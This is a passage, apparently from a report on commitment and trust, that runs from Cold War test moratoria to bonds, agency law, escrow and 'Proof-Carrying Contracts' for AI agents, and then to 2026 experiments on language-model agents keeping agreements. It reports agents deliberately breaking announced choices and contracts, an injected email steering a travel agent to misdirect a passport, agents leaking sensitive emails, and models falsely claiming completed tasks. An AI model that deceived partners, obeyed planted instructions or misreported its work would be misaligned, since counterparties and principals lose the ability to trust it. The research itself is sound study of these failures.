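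Mikhail Gorbachev's first attempt went worse. The Soviet Union stopped all nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and did not resume them for about 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20, as Bidgood and Revill (2026) note in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*. American officials thought the Soviets had given up little. Some believed that the Soviets had rushed through an unusual number of tests beforehand, while the United States still had new weapons to develop. They also remembered that Khrushchev had started a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. And Gorbachev wrote privately to President Reagan only a day before announcing the moratorium on television, which made the moratorium look like propaganda. The Soviets were just as dismissive when Reagan invited their experts to observe a test in Nevada.

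The moratorium may still have helped later. Bidgood and Revill think it revived talks that led to a joint verification experiment in 1988 and the ratification of two older testing treaties in 1990.

Gorbachev also made much larger concessions. In December 1988, for example, he announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops. Kydd discusses his policy as a case of costly reassurance. Forsberg, in *Power, interests and trust*, compares Soviet relations with Germany and Japan and argues that changes in power or interests cannot fully explain the growth of trust, which also required communication. But the Soviet Union was short of money, and a cut that saves money is easier to make, even for an aggressive state. Yoder adds that other states worry less about the intentions of a declining power because they expect to become less vulnerable to it. So the West might have relaxed partly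 because the Soviet Union was getting weaker.

In September 1991 President Bush announced American nuclear cuts, and Gorbachev answered with his own within seven days. Bush had sent an envoy to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television. Bidgood and Revill recommend this kind of private notice, which conflicts with Osgood's rule that the opponent should not be able to anticipate a step. They cannot tell whether the notice, the good relationship between the two leaders or the size of the cuts led Gorbachev to reciprocate.

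### Two things to find out

The dispute over the 1985 moratorium was about intent, since nobody seems to have doubted that Gorbachev could stop Soviet tests. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking apart, and Washington also worried about who would control its weapons. Bush's measures were therefore partly meant to strengthen command and control and to gather and secure short-range nuclear weapons. Such a concession can improve control as well as demonstrate it, because weapons are easier to guard in fewer places.

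The manufacturer from the beginning of this section has 200 AI purchasing agents, which reserve capacity with several suppliers and then cancel all but the cheapest reservation. Suppose a supplier thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the manufacturer's managers are honest and, independently, a 0.5 chance that they control their agents. Honest managers would withdraw the demand for free cancellation with probability 0.9, and dishonest ones with probability 0.2.

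The managers could also announce that all 200 agents will stop cancelling for two weeks from 1 March. The stop succeeds with probability 0.9 if the managers have control and 0.2 if they don't. Dishonest managers would be just as willing as honest ones to attempt it, since they lose little by going two weeks without cancellations.

| What the supplier sees | Belief in honesty | Belief in control | Belief in both |
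|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The demand withdrawn | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| A successful stop | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| The demand withdrawn and a successful stop | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| A failed stop | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

A second concession of the same kind would be worth less to the supplier than one that resolves its remaining doubt. If the supplier already trusts the managers, it gains much more from a successful stop than from another generous clause.

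### Checking the stop

The supplier first needs to know how common cancellations were before 1 March. If the agents had together cancelled about three reservations in a typical fortnight, chance alone would produce a fortnight with no cancellations about 5 percent of the time. If they had cancelled 50, a fortnight with none would almost certainly mean something had changed.

If the supplier checks only some of the agents, it can miss a failure. If ten of the 200 agents keep cancelling and the supplier checks 20 at random, it has about a 34 percent chance of finding none of the ten. Checking 50 cuts this to about 5 percent.

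The manufacturer could also pass the test by switching its agents off for two weeks. This would show that it can shut them down, but not that it can restrain them while they work, so the supplier should check that the agents are still ordering at about the usual rate. It would also be better for the supplier to choose the date, since the manufacturer could pick two weeks in which the agents had little reason to cancel anything.

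Third parties can make an announcement more credible. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* (2012) shows that leaders' intentions can become fully known when firms under intense competition make sufficiently costly adjustments. Something similar might happen here if other suppliers turned away customers to keep capacity free for the manufacturer. A false announcement would then damage the manufacturer's relations with all those suppliers.

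### Who should go first

Suppose A and B each owe the other one concession, and both intend to make it. A can make its agents perform with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.6. If they take turns, the second party acts only after checking that the first has performed.

| Order | Both perform | Only A performs | Only B performs | Neither performs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goes first | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.05 |
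| B goes first | 0.57 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Both at once | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Here the party with less control, B, should concede first, unless an unreturned concession would cause B about 13 times as much loss as it would cause A. If A goes first, it has a 38 percent chance of giving something for nothing, compared with a 3 percent chance that either side does so if B goes first. B should disclose its limited control beforehand, since A might otherwise mistake a failed first concession for bad faith.

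If the doubt is about honesty, the size of the possible loss matters more. Suppose each side gains 20 from a completed exchange, but if a concession is not returned, one side would lose 30 and the other 10. The side that could lose 30 should go first only if it thinks the other will reciprocate with probability at least 0.6. The side that could lose 10 needs a probability of only 1/3, so it can go first when there is less trust.

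The easiest concession to make may not be the most informative. Yoder points out that a weak party that expects to grow stronger has good reason to behave well for now, whatever it plans to do later. An AI company behind its rivals might gladly accept a training limit and abandon it after catching up. The leading company has less to fear from refusing, so a concession from it would be better evidence of its intent.

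Acting at the same time avoids an argument about who should go first, which may be the main reason to do it. It also prevents either side from holding back after seeing the other fail.

### Do early concessions invite exploitation?

The Reagan officials who remembered 1958 were determined not to be fooled by a moratorium again, and any negotiator who concedes first has a similar worry. Osgood's rule that risk should rise only when the other side reciprocates limits the loss from any one step but does not eliminate it. In Kydd's model, a gesture without risk would not be evidence of good faith. A party that cannot bear to lose the first concession therefore needs another kind of guarantee.

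A concession can also weaken the side that makes it, even if the other side is honest. Yoder distinguishes reassurance, in which a party tries to show that its goals are compatible with the other side's, from coercive bargaining, in which it tries to seem hard to satisfy. If the manufacturer drops its demand for a discount to show goodwill, the supplier may conclude that it can raise the price. Yoder notes that states can bargain hard on one issue while offering reassurance on another. The manufacturer could do the same by holding firm on price and conceding on cancellations and inspection. These concessions bear directly on whether it will perform and reveal less about the most it would pay.

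### When the agent is generous by training

A supplier may see an AI agent apologise for a delay, split a disputed cost or accept a late delivery without complaint. A human buyer who made these concessions might be following the owner's wishes, but a language model may make them because its developer trained it to be agreeable, and the owner may not know.

Suppose 80 percent of agents with honest owners accept a late delivery, and so do 75 percent of agents with dishonest owners, because most owners never change the default behaviour. Seeing the concession raises the supplier's estimate of the probability that the owner is honest from 0.5 to only 0.52. If the agent can make the concession only after the owner changes a setting, and 40 percent of honest owners but only 10 percent of dishonest ones change it, the same concession raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8. So the supplier should find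 out how the model behaves without special instructions, and give more weight to concessions that the owner had to authorise.

An agent's generosity can be a sign that the owner lacks control over it. If the owner had told the agent to refuse late deliveries, agreeing to accept them would be evidence that the agent ignores instructions, and the owner might later refuse to honour the agreement with the supplier.

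## Bonds, legal liability and technical enforcement

A *bond* is money or property that a party deposits in advance and forfeits if it does not perform. Unlike a concession, which can only give the other side evidence about a promise, a bond compensates them if the promise fails. The economist Oliver Williamson analysed such deposits in *Credible Commitments* (1983) and called them "hostages", like the relatives whom rulers once sent to a rival's court as security for a treaty. People who expect to break a promise are reluctant to hand over a deposit, so requiring one can help identify reliable partners before a deal. The deposit can also discourage a party from breaking the promise later.

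### A bond in the market for parts

In the earlier market, half of the sellers delivered with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, and nobody traded because the buyer could not tell them apart. Suppose a seller now offers the part for 60, paid in advance, and deposits a bond of 70 with a third party. The third party returns the bond if the part arrives and gives it to the buyer if it does not. A seller who delivers gains 20, after spending 40 on the part. A seller who fails keeps the 60 but forfeits 70, and so loses 10. On average,

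a reliable seller gains 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17,

an unreliable seller gains 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 10 = −7.

Only reliable sellers offer these terms, so the buyer, who spends 20 on preparation, expects 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10, which is also 17. The two sides share the full gain of 34, as they would if the buyer could see how reliable the seller was.

The bond achieves this without making any seller more likely to deliver. It also insures the buyer. If the buyer knew that p was 0.9 and paid the Nash price of 53 without a bond, a failed delivery would cost it 73, compared with 10 under the bond.

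The bond also gives sellers a reason to improve. Without it, an unreliable seller would gain nothing by spending 10 on better controls, because the buyer could not verify the result. Once the seller posts a bond, the same spending lets it enter the market and earn 17, or 7 after paying for the controls. Deliberate cheats could still pass a trial order and then keep the main payment without delivering, but they do better to deliver as long as making the part costs them less than the 70 they would forfeit.

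A bond sorts sellers by how reliable they think they are, and a firm can be wrong about its AI agents. If a firm thinks its p is 0.9 when it is really 0.1, it will offer the bond, and the buyer will lose 7 on average. A bond of 100 with a price of 63 prevents this loss, because the buyer gains 17 whether or not the part arrives. With a bond above 100, the buyer would prefer the delivery to fail and might try to obstruct it.

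### Where bonds fall short

Some reliable sellers do not have 70 to post as a bond. An insurer could post it for a fee, but the expected payout is 7 for a reliable seller and 63 for an unreliable one. An insurer that cannot tell them apart and charges the average of 35 will drive the reliable sellers away, since they would lose 11 on each sale. The insurer then faces the hidden information problem that the buyer had. Insurers may handle it better, because one that covers thousands of orders can afford to test a seller's agents. But if 100 reliable sellers run their agents on the same model, an insurer that expects to pay out 700 could face claims of 7,000 at once.

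The third party also has to decide whether the seller performed. Suppose it gets one case in five wrong, both when the part arrived and when it didn't. A reliable seller's expected gain then falls to 5.8, and an unreliable seller enters the market because it can now expect to gain 4.2. On these terms, the bond keeps unreliable sellers out only if the third party gets no more than one case in eight wrong.

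The buyer has a reason to cause such mistakes, because it can keep a good part, call it defective and claim 70 as well. To avoid this danger, Williamson suggested a hostage that its giver values but its holder does not. A bond that goes to charity after a failure would have this property. It would still deter unreliable sellers, but the buyer would lose its insurance, and its expected gain would fall from 17 to 10.

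Money cannot repair every harm. It cannot restore the months an AI company loses by holding back while its partner's agents keep training. If breaking a training agreement would give a company a lasting lead, a bond deters its managers only if they would lose more by forfeiting it than gain from the lead. The research agents that launch a forbidden run lose nothing, so the bond affects their conduct only if it leads the managers to control them better.

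### When an AI agent's promise binds its principal

Legal liability resembles a bond, except that nobody deposits money in advance. A court can order the party that broke a contract to pay, but it first has to decide whose promise it was.

An agent has *actual authority* when it acts within its mandate, including whatever the mandate implies. If a workshop owner sets a €10,000 limit and his agent agrees to pay €9,000, he therefore owes the €9,000 even if he later changes his mind.

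*Apparent authority* protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that an agent has permission. Suppose the owner has paid for twenty orders of about €9,000 and then lowers the limit to €8,000 without telling the supplier. The supplier can argue that the owner's conduct made the next €9,000 order look authorised. Stanford Law School notes that this doctrine may be particularly relevant to AI agents, because outsiders see what the agent does but not what its user told it. A new supplier who has only the agent's word would have a weaker case.

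*Ratification* has a narrower meaning in agency law than it does for Putnam. A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards. If the agent exceeded its €8,000 limit but the owner takes the tubing and uses it, he will struggle to argue that the agent had no right to buy it.

Businesses can also be liable for what their software tells customers, even when nobody intended the promise. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a chatbot told a customer that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket, although the airline's terms allowed no such refund. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the airline's defence was that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and had to answer for its own statements. But the tribunal saw the chatbot as just one part of the airline's website, so the airline was liable for what it told customers.

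### Whether software can be an agent in law

A program cannot consent to work for anyone, so these doctrines apply to it only by analogy. They may fit the people behind it better. According to Stanford Law School, a company that operates a shopping agent for customers might itself be their legal agent, and would then owe them duties such as loyalty. Some companies already state in their terms of service that they are their customers' agents. Others may prefer to call themselves independent contractors to avoid those duties.

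Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the analogy between AI agents and legal agents fails because agency law assumes one principal and one agent, even when several such pairs form a chain. But the model's trainer, the company that hosts it, the application developer and the user all shape an AI agent's behaviour. Outsiders can also shape it by planting instructions in documents the agent reads. If the agent signs a bad deal, the injured party may struggle to show whose contribution caused it.

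The rule of *respondeat superior* makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Cheong and colleagues doubt that courts can use it to make AI providers pay, because it does not fit the way companies deploy AI. An AI agent also has nothing to lose from a lawsuit, so the law can act only on the people and companies around it.

Suppliers who want to hold somebody liable also need to know who the principal is. Riedl and Desai point out that agency law encourages agents to disclose whom they represent, so that the third party can decide whether to deal with that person. They add that computer scientists have largely ignored the issue. In payments, a "merchant of record" already takes on some liability for the company that provides the goods. A similar firm could accept liability for an AI agent's promises, which would give the supplier a known party with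 assets to pursue.

### Settled rules and open disputes

Under well-settled U.S. law, software can form a contract for its user. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Ohio's version, reproduced by the legal database Trellis, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The act leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law, so the parties can still argue about mistakes or what they agreed to.

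The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2025) from UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, takes a similar approach. A contract does not become invalid merely because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to whoever used the system to perform it, even if the result was unexpected.

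An exception prevents the other side from relying on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. One customer told a General Motors dealer's chatbot that its offers were irrevocable and then got it to accept one dollar for a new car. Under this exception, he could hardly insist on the sale. But the supplier who received a €9,000 order had no reason to suspect a secret limit of €8,000, so the owner would probably have to pay.

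Gilbert + Tobin object that it is hard to say what someone should reasonably expect from an AI system, because with AI "the unexpected is to be expected". A supplier could argue that anyone who uses a language model should expect strange orders. If that argument succeeded, the exception would protect almost nobody.

The model law has no force until a state enacts it, and Kern argues that cross-border trade still needs more harmonised rules. Businesses can settle some of these questions in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard terms for this, but the European Law Institute had not approved them as of the May 2026 draft.

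Courts have also had to decide whose knowledge counts when both sides use software. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, a technical fault cut Quoine's cryptocurrency platform off from outside price data. The trading program of one user, B2C2, fell back on a preset price. The fault also led the platform to sell other traders' holdings at the best available price, which was B2C2's and about 250 times better for B2C2 than the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades. It argued that human traders would have noticed the mistake and that the law should treat the programs as agents whose knowledge belonged to their users.

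The courts disagreed. The programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output) and had done exactly what their programmers intended, so the courts looked at what the programmer had known. This reasoning is harder to apply to a language model that negotiates a price no programmer chose. UNCITRAL's model law covers both kinds of system. Its exception depends on what the parties could expect, so applying it doesn't require deciding what a program knew.

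Legal scholars disagree about how to fill the gap. Gilbert + Tobin describe Lauren Scholz's proposal to treat algorithms as "constructive agents", which would apply agency law to the companies using them without making the algorithms legal persons. Another scholar, Oliver, would treat anyone who deploys an AI agent as making an open offer to contract on whatever terms it proposes. Courts would then not have to determine what the program believed. But the agent would have almost unlimited authority to bind its owner, so the owner with an €8,000 limit would owe €9,000 even if he had never made a larger order look authorised. Scholz's approach leaves more room for such limits, but the supplier then has to find out about them.

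### Judgments that nobody can collect

The value of even a clear legal right depends on the chance of collecting the money. In the market for parts, suppose there is no bond, but a court orders a seller who fails to deliver to pay 70. If buyers always collect, this has the same effect as the bond. If they collect only half the time, an unreliable seller still expects to gain 24.5 by selling. At a price of 60, buyers would have to collect in more than 89 percent of failures to keep unreliable sellers out.

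An insolvent principal may be unable to pay damages. If the workshop can pay only 15 percent of its debts, the supplier would recover €1,350 of its €9,000 claim, so a lawsuit that costs €2,000 is not worth bringing. An owner close to bankruptcy can foresee this, so the threat of being sued will not influence him much.

If the principal is in another country, the supplier may win at home and then need a court in that country to recognise the judgment. Arbitration can make this easier, because most countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention and agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards. But the supplier still has to find assets in the principal's country, and the cost rules out small claims.

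States are even harder to pursue. They generally have some immunity in foreign courts, with exceptions for commercial dealings, and the law usually protects property they use for public purposes from seizure. An international court can hear a dispute between two states over a training limit only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police force to enforce its ruling. A bond held in a neutral country would avoid some of these problems because the injured party would not have to seize anything afterwards, but governments may be unwilling to deposit enough money to matter.

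### Escrow and smart contracts

Technical enforcement is meant to prevent a breach rather than compensate for it. The simplest version is *escrow*, in which a third party holds the payment until the seller delivers. The buyer cannot then withhold the money, and a seller who fails to deliver receives nothing.

In the market for parts, escrow makes trade possible even when the buyer cannot tell reliable sellers from unreliable ones. If the seller receives 50 on delivery, both kinds accept, because neither loses anything by failing to deliver, and the buyer gains 5 on average. The buyer still prepares for many deliveries that never arrive, but a small deposit from the seller solves this.

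| Terms | Sellers who accept | Buyer's expected gain per order | Reliable seller | Unreliable seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow, 50 on delivery | both kinds | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 60 in advance, bond of 70 | reliable only | 17 | 17 | −7 |
| Escrow, 60 on delivery, deposit of 3 | reliable only | 16.3 | 17.7 | −0.7 |

With escrow, a deposit of 3 can replace a bond of 70, because a seller who fails to perform already loses the price. A reliable seller with little capital may be able to afford this more easily, provided it can pay for production before receiving the buyer's money. But the smaller deposit gives the buyer less insurance, since a failure costs the buyer 17 instead of 10.

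A *smart contract* automates the arrangement with a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The program could hold digital money for the tubing and pay the supplier when the carrier reports delivery. Neither side can stop the payment, but the program cannot check the delivery itself, so it also pays if the carrier's report is false.

*The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, published by the American Arbitration Association in April 2026, presents smart contracts as cases where the transaction runs smoothly but accountability, intent and recourse remain unclear. Under UNCITRAL's model law, a contract is not invalid merely because its terms are in computer code or depend on changing data, but this rule does not settle what happens when the data are wrong.

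### The travel contract

Ciliberto and colleagues propose Proof-Carrying Contracts, which extend automatic enforcement beyond blockchains. The agent runs inside a controlled environment called the *Airlock* and can affect the outside world only through tools that the contract lists. Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will not break the contract, and the tool runs only if the proof succeeds.

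In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent, which has its own reasons to favour certain hotels. The contract sets three limits. The agent may commit at most €2,000 to bookings, including fees. It may send the passport only to the designated consulate. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

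Before signing, both sides check which software the Airlock is running. They also choose an "expert", here a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, to rate hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock then takes custody of the passport and the agency's €300 fee, which is separate from the travel budget.

In the sample session, the agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere because it pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating and receives a 5. A second request returns the same 5 because the contract keeps the original rating. The agent then finds the Hotel Aurora, which scores 8, and books a night there for €900.

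Next, the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, asking it to send the passport to an unapproved address. The agent tries to send it, and the Airlock refuses again because the agent cannot prove that the address belongs to the consulate, not because it has detected the trick. The agent's request for the €300 before the visa arrives also fails. Once the hotels are booked and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves that it has met the goal and the Airlock pays the agency. The family cannot block the payment. If the consulate had refused the visa, or 30 days had passed, the family would have got the €300 back.

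The proof concerns one action at a time. Let C stand for the contract's limits and D for a description of everything a tool might do. The Airlock requires a proof that, for every situation s that fits what the agent can see and respects the limits, and every situation s′ that the action could bring about,

if D(action, s, s′), then C(s′).

For example, with €900 already committed, a booking that could cost €1,200 after fees might take the total to €2,100, so no valid proof exists. A booking that can cost at most €1,100 passes. The same test applies at every moment during the booking, as well as to its final result.

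Finding a proof can be hard, but checking one is much easier, so the agent finds the proof and the Airlock only has to check it. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools. They don't need to write a rule for every permitted action, because the agent can follow any plan whose steps it can justify. While the agent prepares a proof, the Airlock monitors for other problems, such as an approaching deadline, and can end the contract itself.

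### Guarantees and assumptions

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's limits hold from its start to its close, whatever the agent tries to do. The agency receives its fee only if the agent has met the goal, and the contract terminates early only for a reason it states. If there is a deadline, payment or termination begins by then. The proof does not guarantee that the agent will complete the trip, or that the bank will complete a transfer that the Airlock orders.

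These results depend on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to be honest. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Assumption | What could happen in the travel contract if it is false |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A false proof lets the agent spend €2,300 |
| The tool descriptions cover every possible effect | A hotel adds a fee that the description left out |
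| The Airlock's own routine starts the contract within its limits and keeps it there | The deadline passes while the routine waits |
| The Airlock runs as specified | Somebody changes the passport's destination after the check |
| The records match the world | The log shows a booking that the hotel never confirmed |
| The clauses protect what the parties care about | The agent books each night in a different town |
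| The agent has no other way to act | It sends the passport through an unmonitored connection |

The assumption about the clauses may cause the most trouble in practice, because nobody can prove that a contract expresses everything its signers want. The travel contract, for example, does not require refundable rooms. If the consulate refuses the visa after the agent has booked the hotels, the family gets its €300 back but may still owe up to €2,000 for rooms it cannot use. Expert ratings can also be manipulated, since a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the AI model that assesses it.

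Tool descriptions depend on companies outside the contract. A payment provider has to respect the spending limits it receives, and a hotel has to keep the rooms it has confirmed. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reusable modules for common tasks such as payments, so that experts can check each tool once instead of for every contract. They also want the parties to record who is responsible for each remaining assumption and what happens if it fails. Deposits or insurance could cover some of those failures, but the parties would again have to agree on who holds the money and who decides whether a failure occurred.

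The proofs have been checked by computer in the proof language Lean, but Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical evaluation to later work. It would have to measure whether agents can find proofs in time, what the system costs and how often it blocks useful actions. They also acknowledge that reliable enforcement could support harmful agreements or make threats more credible.

### Which promises fit

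Payments are well suited to technical enforcement because a third party can take control of the money before anybody relies on the promise. With €9,000 in the Airlock, the tubing supplier no longer has to worry that the owner will find a cheaper offer and refuse to pay. The parties still have to agree on what counts as delivery and who will check the steel's quality. If they choose a careless inspector, the Airlock will release or withhold the money based on the inspector's mistakes.

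Technical enforcement also suits access to data, at least until the data leave the system. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails with sensitive details, such as bank accounts and medical records, after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. Compensation cannot make those details private again, so preventing the disclosure is much better than having a right to sue. But once the consulate has a copy of the passport, the Airlock cannot control what the staff do with it.

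A hotel booking fits less well. The Airlock can require a genuine confirmation before it pays the agency, but it cannot make the hotel accommodate the family in August. The system has almost no control over promises about what the principal will do later. For example, the workshop owner can promise to buy from nobody else for a year and still call another supplier.

The six-month training agreement is partly enforceable. An Airlock could hold the credentials for each company's main computing cluster and require proof that a run is within the limit before any agent launches it there. The agents then could not exceed the limit on that cluster, even if they pursued only their research targets. The clause would have to count related runs together so that agents could not evade the limit by splitting a large run.

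The managers could still rent other computers. This would be a deliberate choice, unlike the breaches the Airlock prevents, so a large bond might deter it even though a bond has no direct effect on the agents. The companies would have to agree on how to detect runs on undeclared computers and on who would judge the evidence.

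## How language-model agents keep or break agreements in experiments

The examples so far used invented chances of performance. In 2026 several research groups measured how often language-model agents do what they have announced or signed. In most of these experiments the agent that makes a promise also has to perform it, and there is no owner who could refuse, so a broken promise is the performer's failure. Other studies test whether the negotiator stays within its mandate. Only one of them, a market that Anthropic ran for its own staff, had people hand over goods that their agents had traded.

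### Announcements that the agents did not choose

In a game called the Diner's Dilemma, a group agrees to split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish gives a diner enjoyment worth 5 and costs 2, while an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. If five diners all order the cheap dish, each gains 3. If one switches to the expensive dish, that diner gains 6.8 and the others gain 1.8 each. If everybody switches, each gains only 2.

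In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on this and five other standard games. Each model read the rules, the other players' announcements and a statement of what it had publicly announced, then made one private choice. On average, the choice differed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 56.6 percent and GPT-5 at 63.9 percent.

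Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements to the models and covered every possible one, so that all nine models faced the same choices. This makes the comparison between models fair, but the average is a poor estimate of how often agents break announcements they make themselves. In one game, for example, players contribute between zero and five tokens to a shared pool, and each does best by contributing nothing. An agent that ignored its announcement and always contributed nothing would contradict five of the six possible announcements. The prompt also told the models to maximise their payout, and breaking an announcement had no later consequences.

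Shi and colleagues expect that agents that break promises assigned to them would also break promises they chose themselves. But these agents might keep their own promises, because they can choose ones they will keep.

The models departed from their agreements 72.9 percent of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, but only 38.4 percent of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense.

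Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the written reasoning behind 20,428 departures. For most of the nine models, the reasoning usually gave no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking a promise. The prompt had asked only for brief reasoning, so this is weak evidence that the models didn't notice. If they didn't, a buyer who screens an agent's reasoning for plans to deceive would miss most breaches.

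### Promises that agents made themselves

Agents wrote their own announcements in a companion study by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *When Agents Lie*. Five agents played each of the same six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a choice to the others and then made its actual choice. Afterwards, all five could see which agents had done what they announced.

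In groups of a single model, the rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 contradicted its announcement 96.7 percent of the time in the Diner's Dilemma, but only 15.3 percent in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Claude Opus 4.6 never contradicted its announcement in the effort game, but did so 61.9 percent of the time in a game where somebody has to volunteer to accept a loss. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. A model's clean record in one kind of deal is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

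In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had already written more than 90 percent of the breaches into their private plans, so the breaches look deliberate. But the planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have given agents the idea that the two could differ.

Agents sometimes break an announcement without hurting anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and they earned 2.99 each, close to the maximum for the group.

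Repeating the game made some agents more honest. Claude agents contradicted all their announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent in later rounds. GPT-5.2 agents contradicted at least 90 percent of theirs in every round.

More honest announcements did not always lead to better results, however. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, nearly all of them began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they had stopped promising to cooperate and truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but each still earned 2 a round instead of the 3 they would have earned by cooperating.

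A lone Llama agent did badly among other models. It averaged 0.82 a round with four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 with four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. It tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, and they then ordered the expensive one. When it announced last, after hearing everyone else, instead of first, its average fell to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and to −0.10 among Claude agents. The gap persisted for all ten rounds, although the Llama agent saw the broken promises each time. Most of the other games produced much smaller gaps, because the others' gains in those games do not come directly out of a trusting player's payoff.

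### Supply contracts that agents can breach

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulation closer to a business deal. In the simulation, ContractSim, a caterer supplies a customer over eleven weeks, with payments and deliveries alternating. Ingredient prices can change, food can spoil and some ingredients may never arrive. Nobody enforces the contract, and the two sides cannot talk or renegotiate after signing.

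To separate performance from bargaining skill, Sajja and colleagues wrote 180 contracts for the models to carry out. Each model's partner was a program that kept the contract as long as the model did. The table shows how the models behaved as suppliers.

| Supplier | Contracts it was first to break | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 |
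| Program that tries to comply | 2.8% | 49.0 |

The complying program also broke a few contracts, presumably when prices or losses prevented it from delivering. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned more than the program by breaking many more contracts. In one logged case, a Claude supplier delivered on schedule until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then deliberately stopped.

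GPT-5.6 Sol was the first to break 90 percent of its contracts as a customer, typically by withholding the final payment once all the food had arrived. This is the last-batch problem from the tubing example. The breaches raised its average result by about 6 percent, to 366 from the 344 that a complying customer program achieved. A complying customer ended with about 144 if the supplier never delivered. A customer that hoped for even one more contract with a reliable supplier would therefore have had good reason to pay.

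The models broke contracts about as often when a complying supplier had a 95 percent chance of fulfilling them as when it had a 55 percent chance, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning, done with the help of a language model, classed 93.6 percent of the customers' breaches as deliberate but only 55.6 percent of the suppliers'. As suppliers, the three models broke an average of 29 percent of contracts. If 55.6 percent of those breaches were deliberate, the models broke about 16 percent of contracts by choice and 13 percent through error or inability. The threat of losing a bond might deter the deliberate breaches but would do little to prevent the rest.

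Across both roles, the models broke between 16 and 90 percent of contracts with cooperative partners when they were told only to maximise their own result. When Sajja and colleagues also told them not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, and the models' results fell too. With both additions, customers did about as well as the complying program and suppliers did much worse, so the models seem to have been worse than the program at making a profit within the contract.

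An owner who wants more profit therefore has a reason to leave out such an instruction. The other side usually cannot see whether it is there.

The agents were better at protecting themselves. When a partner never performed, they nearly always stopped performing too, though Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 as a supplier before it stopped.

These rates come from contracts that the researchers wrote. Agents might be more or less likely to keep terms they had negotiated themselves. The simulation also ended after eleven weeks, so a breach had no consequences for an agent after that point.

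### Promises beyond the performer's reach

A negotiator can cause a breach by signing terms that the performer may be unable to meet even if it tries. In a separate part of ContractSim, the same three models negotiated 162 times and reached 159 agreements. A supplier that tried to comply would have had, on average, a 90 percent chance of fulfilling these contracts. About 15 percent of the contracts left someone worse off than they would have been with no deal.

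None of the contracts said what would happen if something went wrong, such as by giving a right to deliver a substitute dish. The models added such clauses when Sajja and colleagues told them to, but the contracts became hardly any easier to fulfil. The models did worst when prices and losses were least predictable. In one such setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually conceded did better.

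Tang and colleagues measured promises that the agent had no means of keeping. They wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and sent them to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9 percent of their replies failed. Most of these failures were empty promises, and in the rest, 8.7 percent of all replies, the model claimed to have already done what the user wanted.

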